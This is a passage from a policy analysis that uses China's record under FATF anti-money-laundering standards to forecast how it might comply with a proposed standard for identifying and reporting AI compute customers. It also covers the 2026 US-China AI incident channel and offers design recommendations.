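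The American case shows that FATF pressure can do little when a powerful government changes its mind. The United States earned a better FATF rating on ownership in 2024 and abandoned most of the underlying rule the next year. FATF has put it in enhanced follow-up and given it three years to complete a roadmap. That is uncomfortable for a founding member, but no foreign bank will stop dealing in dollars because of it. China has less of this protection because its banks need dollars more than American banks need yuan. This is one reason to think FATF did influence China, though nobody can separate that influence from China's domestic motives.

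A standard for checking compute customers has no settled equivalent of the FATF's grey list. The threat Egan and Heim propose, withholding American chips, is already weak against China and weakens further as Chinese chipmakers advance. Washington could instead offer more chips in return for compliance. The case-by-case licences of January 2026 are a small precedent, because they require recipients to check their customers, but governments have shown no sign of offering more. The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* reports that the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said export controls were not on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI in September 2026.

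Each government would have one other means of pressure, which is to stop sending its own reports if the other stops. This works only if both value the reports they receive. China would value information about Chinese developers who rent computing abroad, especially those it had not authorised. The United States would want much the same information about China, so a trade is possible, although each side would be asking the other to disclose what it most wants to hide.

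### What the US–China AI dialogue covers

In late September 2026, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical apart from the American preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence". The governments will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a communication channel for incidents. Neither text mentions identifying compute customers, reporting on them or inspecting data centres.

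American officials have described the channel's purpose more fully than Chinese officials have. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the summit that the US had proposed the channel and that it would be for national security incidents. He later listed uncontrollable agents and non-state attackers as dangers on which the two sides might agree, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. In November he said he expected the two countries to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

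EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that it was unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. It is also unclear whether the talks planned for Shenzhen that month took place.

Chinese official statements have been friendly but have contained few commitments. After the summit, the foreign ministry said that all parties could strengthen exchanges and seek consensus as the technology developed, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Earlier that month, the ministry had dismissed American technology leaders' calls to pace AI development as "fear-mongering". Beijing seems willing to discuss accidents and criminals but suspicious of anything that might slow its own developers. It could see a compute customer standard as a safeguard against accidents and criminals or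 as a way to slow its developers, depending largely on whether the standard came with limits on how much computing a customer could use.

The dialogue could still lay some of the groundwork for a compute standard. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. A compute standard needs the same two steps. He also thought the channel's survival in tense periods would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US official, suggested that the summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship could support.

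The incident channel will also provide the first direct evidence on unprompted sharing, a duty on which the financial record provides poor evidence. If China uses the channel to warn the United States about an incident that Americans had not yet noticed, that would be more relevant than anything CAMLMAC has done. A year without alerts would be harder to interpret, since there might have been nothing to report.

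### A forecast for the six duties

The estimates in the table are editorial judgements, not findings by FATF or any other source. They assume that China has signed a compute customer standard that binds the United States on the same terms. In the present climate, China seems unlikely to sign such a standard in the next year or two.

| Duty | Expected performance | Main evidence | Confidence | What would change the estimate |
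|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the law | Rules for large providers in about two years; resellers and private data centres much later | Online lenders came under supervision in about two years, while covering other businesses took almost six | Fairly high | A dispute between ministries, or a ban on some rentals in place of reporting |
| Identify the customer | Good at confirming who signed the contract, uneven at judging what the computing is for | Strong identity database but generic monitoring in banks; compute providers have far fewer customers | Medium | FATF's new grade for Chinese financial institutions, due in 2027 |
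| Find the owner | Fair for private companies, poor for state-linked ones | Low rating in 2019, a register since 2024, and state companies that need name only a legal representative | Medium for private companies, high for state-linked ones | An independent test of the register, or a rule that providers may search it |
| Supervise providers | A slow start, then serious inspections of private providers and gentler ones of state carriers | The PBC's quick progress with payment companies; a fine too small to trouble a large state bank | Medium | Published orders that made a state carrier drop or re-examine a customer |
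| Answer foreign requests | Replies to most requests about ordinary private companies, often within two weeks if urgent; little of use on military or strategic customers | CAMLMAC's response times, and the files China withheld from FATF | Medium for private companies, fairly high for sensitive ones | A prompt and complete answer about a leading Chinese developer |
| Share without being asked | Rare when officials have to decide case by case, fairly reliable if the format and date are fixed | CAMLMAC sent few requests abroad, but exchanged data monthly with Australia and exchanges tax records every year | Medium | Early use of the AI incident channel by China |

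The forecasts for domestic duties could easily be too low. China has put great effort into controlling technology companies when its leaders cared about the result, and a few large cloud firms would find it hard to resist. The forecasts for exchange with foreign governments seem more likely to be too high. A diplomatic crisis could end cooperation in a day, as it did for criminal cases in August 2022, and nobody could have predicted that date from CAMLMAC's response times.

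The table also leaves out American performance, which would affect China's. Suppose a Delaware company rented 10,000 chips from a Chinese provider, and the Chinese authority asked its American counterpart who owned the company. The American authority could not look up a US owner in FinCEN's database, and state registries generally do not collect ownership information. It might get the name from the company's bank, but only after a further request. China could then fairly complain that it was giving more information than it received. This is a reason to have providers collect ownership details directly from customers, as Egan and Heim proposed, rather than relying on national registers.

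### Designs that suit the forecast

If China is better at fixed tasks than at discretionary ones, a compute standard should leave little to discretion. Its core could be the monthly exchange of owners' names suggested earlier for China and Singapore. Each government would also list the other country's companies that had contracted for more than a set amount of computing on its territory. The standard could also include suspicion-based reports, but it should not depend on them.

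The lists need not include exact totals. A government that learned only that a customer had crossed the threshold could still ask about that customer, and would learn much less about the other side's stock of chips. The provider could keep the exact figures for inspectors to examine if a dispute arose. Leaving out totals would make it harder to spot a customer who had split a run among several countries, because nobody could add up the parts. A compromise would be to report broad bands, such as one to three times the threshold.

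Requests about particular customers would need a deadline. If an authority had five working days to answer an urgent request, a question sent on day 45 of the 90-day run described earlier would bring an answer by about day 52, with more than five weeks of training left. An authority that could not answer fully would have to send what it had and explain what was missing. A missed deadline should count as a refusal after a short grace period, so that a government could not avoid the political consequences of refusing by staying silent. This matters because, in FATF's record on China, some of the foreign governments that complained had received no reply.

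Reviewers would have to judge results as well as laws. They could sample customer files, trace the owners independently and record how often the provider had identified them correctly. They could also check what share of urgent requests an authority had answered on time. A government could occasionally ask about a customer whose owner it already knew. One wrong answer might be an honest mistake, but a pattern of wrong answers about one kind of customer would be harder to explain that way. China would have the same right to test American answers.

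FATF's timetable is too slow for compute reporting. Its roadmaps give countries three years to make their most important improvements. If the computing used for leading models doubles every six to twelve months, as Egan and Heim expected, it will grow 8- to 64-fold in that time. An annual review would be expensive but feasible for a few dozen providers. It would also take advantage of China's habit of acting shortly before assessors arrive.

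Reviewers should be able to return early if a country weakens its law. FATF took until October 2026 to adopt a lower rating for American rules that had changed in March 2025, so for 19 months the official rating overstated what companies had to report. Requiring countries to notify the other members of any such change, and then re-rating them quickly, would eliminate most of that delay.

Military and intelligence customers are the hardest to fit into compute reporting. Neither Beijing nor Washington would hand over their details, and a standard that demanded them would probably produce false answers. It might be better to let each government exclude such customers openly and declare how many it had excluded. A sudden rise in the number would at least prompt questions. But the exemption would cover some of the training runs that other countries worry about most, and a well-connected civilian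 developer could try to use it to avoid reporting. Reviewers should record that part of the system as unverified, and should not rate it well just because they have no evidence against it.

Governments should know the penalties for failing before they sign. The threat of delisting helped open China's audit files because Congress had set both the test and the deadline. For computing, the most credible penalty may be the withdrawal of a reward, such as licences for a set number of chips each year, renewed only after a satisfactory review. American politicians would have to agree to sell China chips that many of them want to withhold. Without such a bargain, China would still have good reasons to run customer checks for its own purposes, but little reason to show other governments the results.
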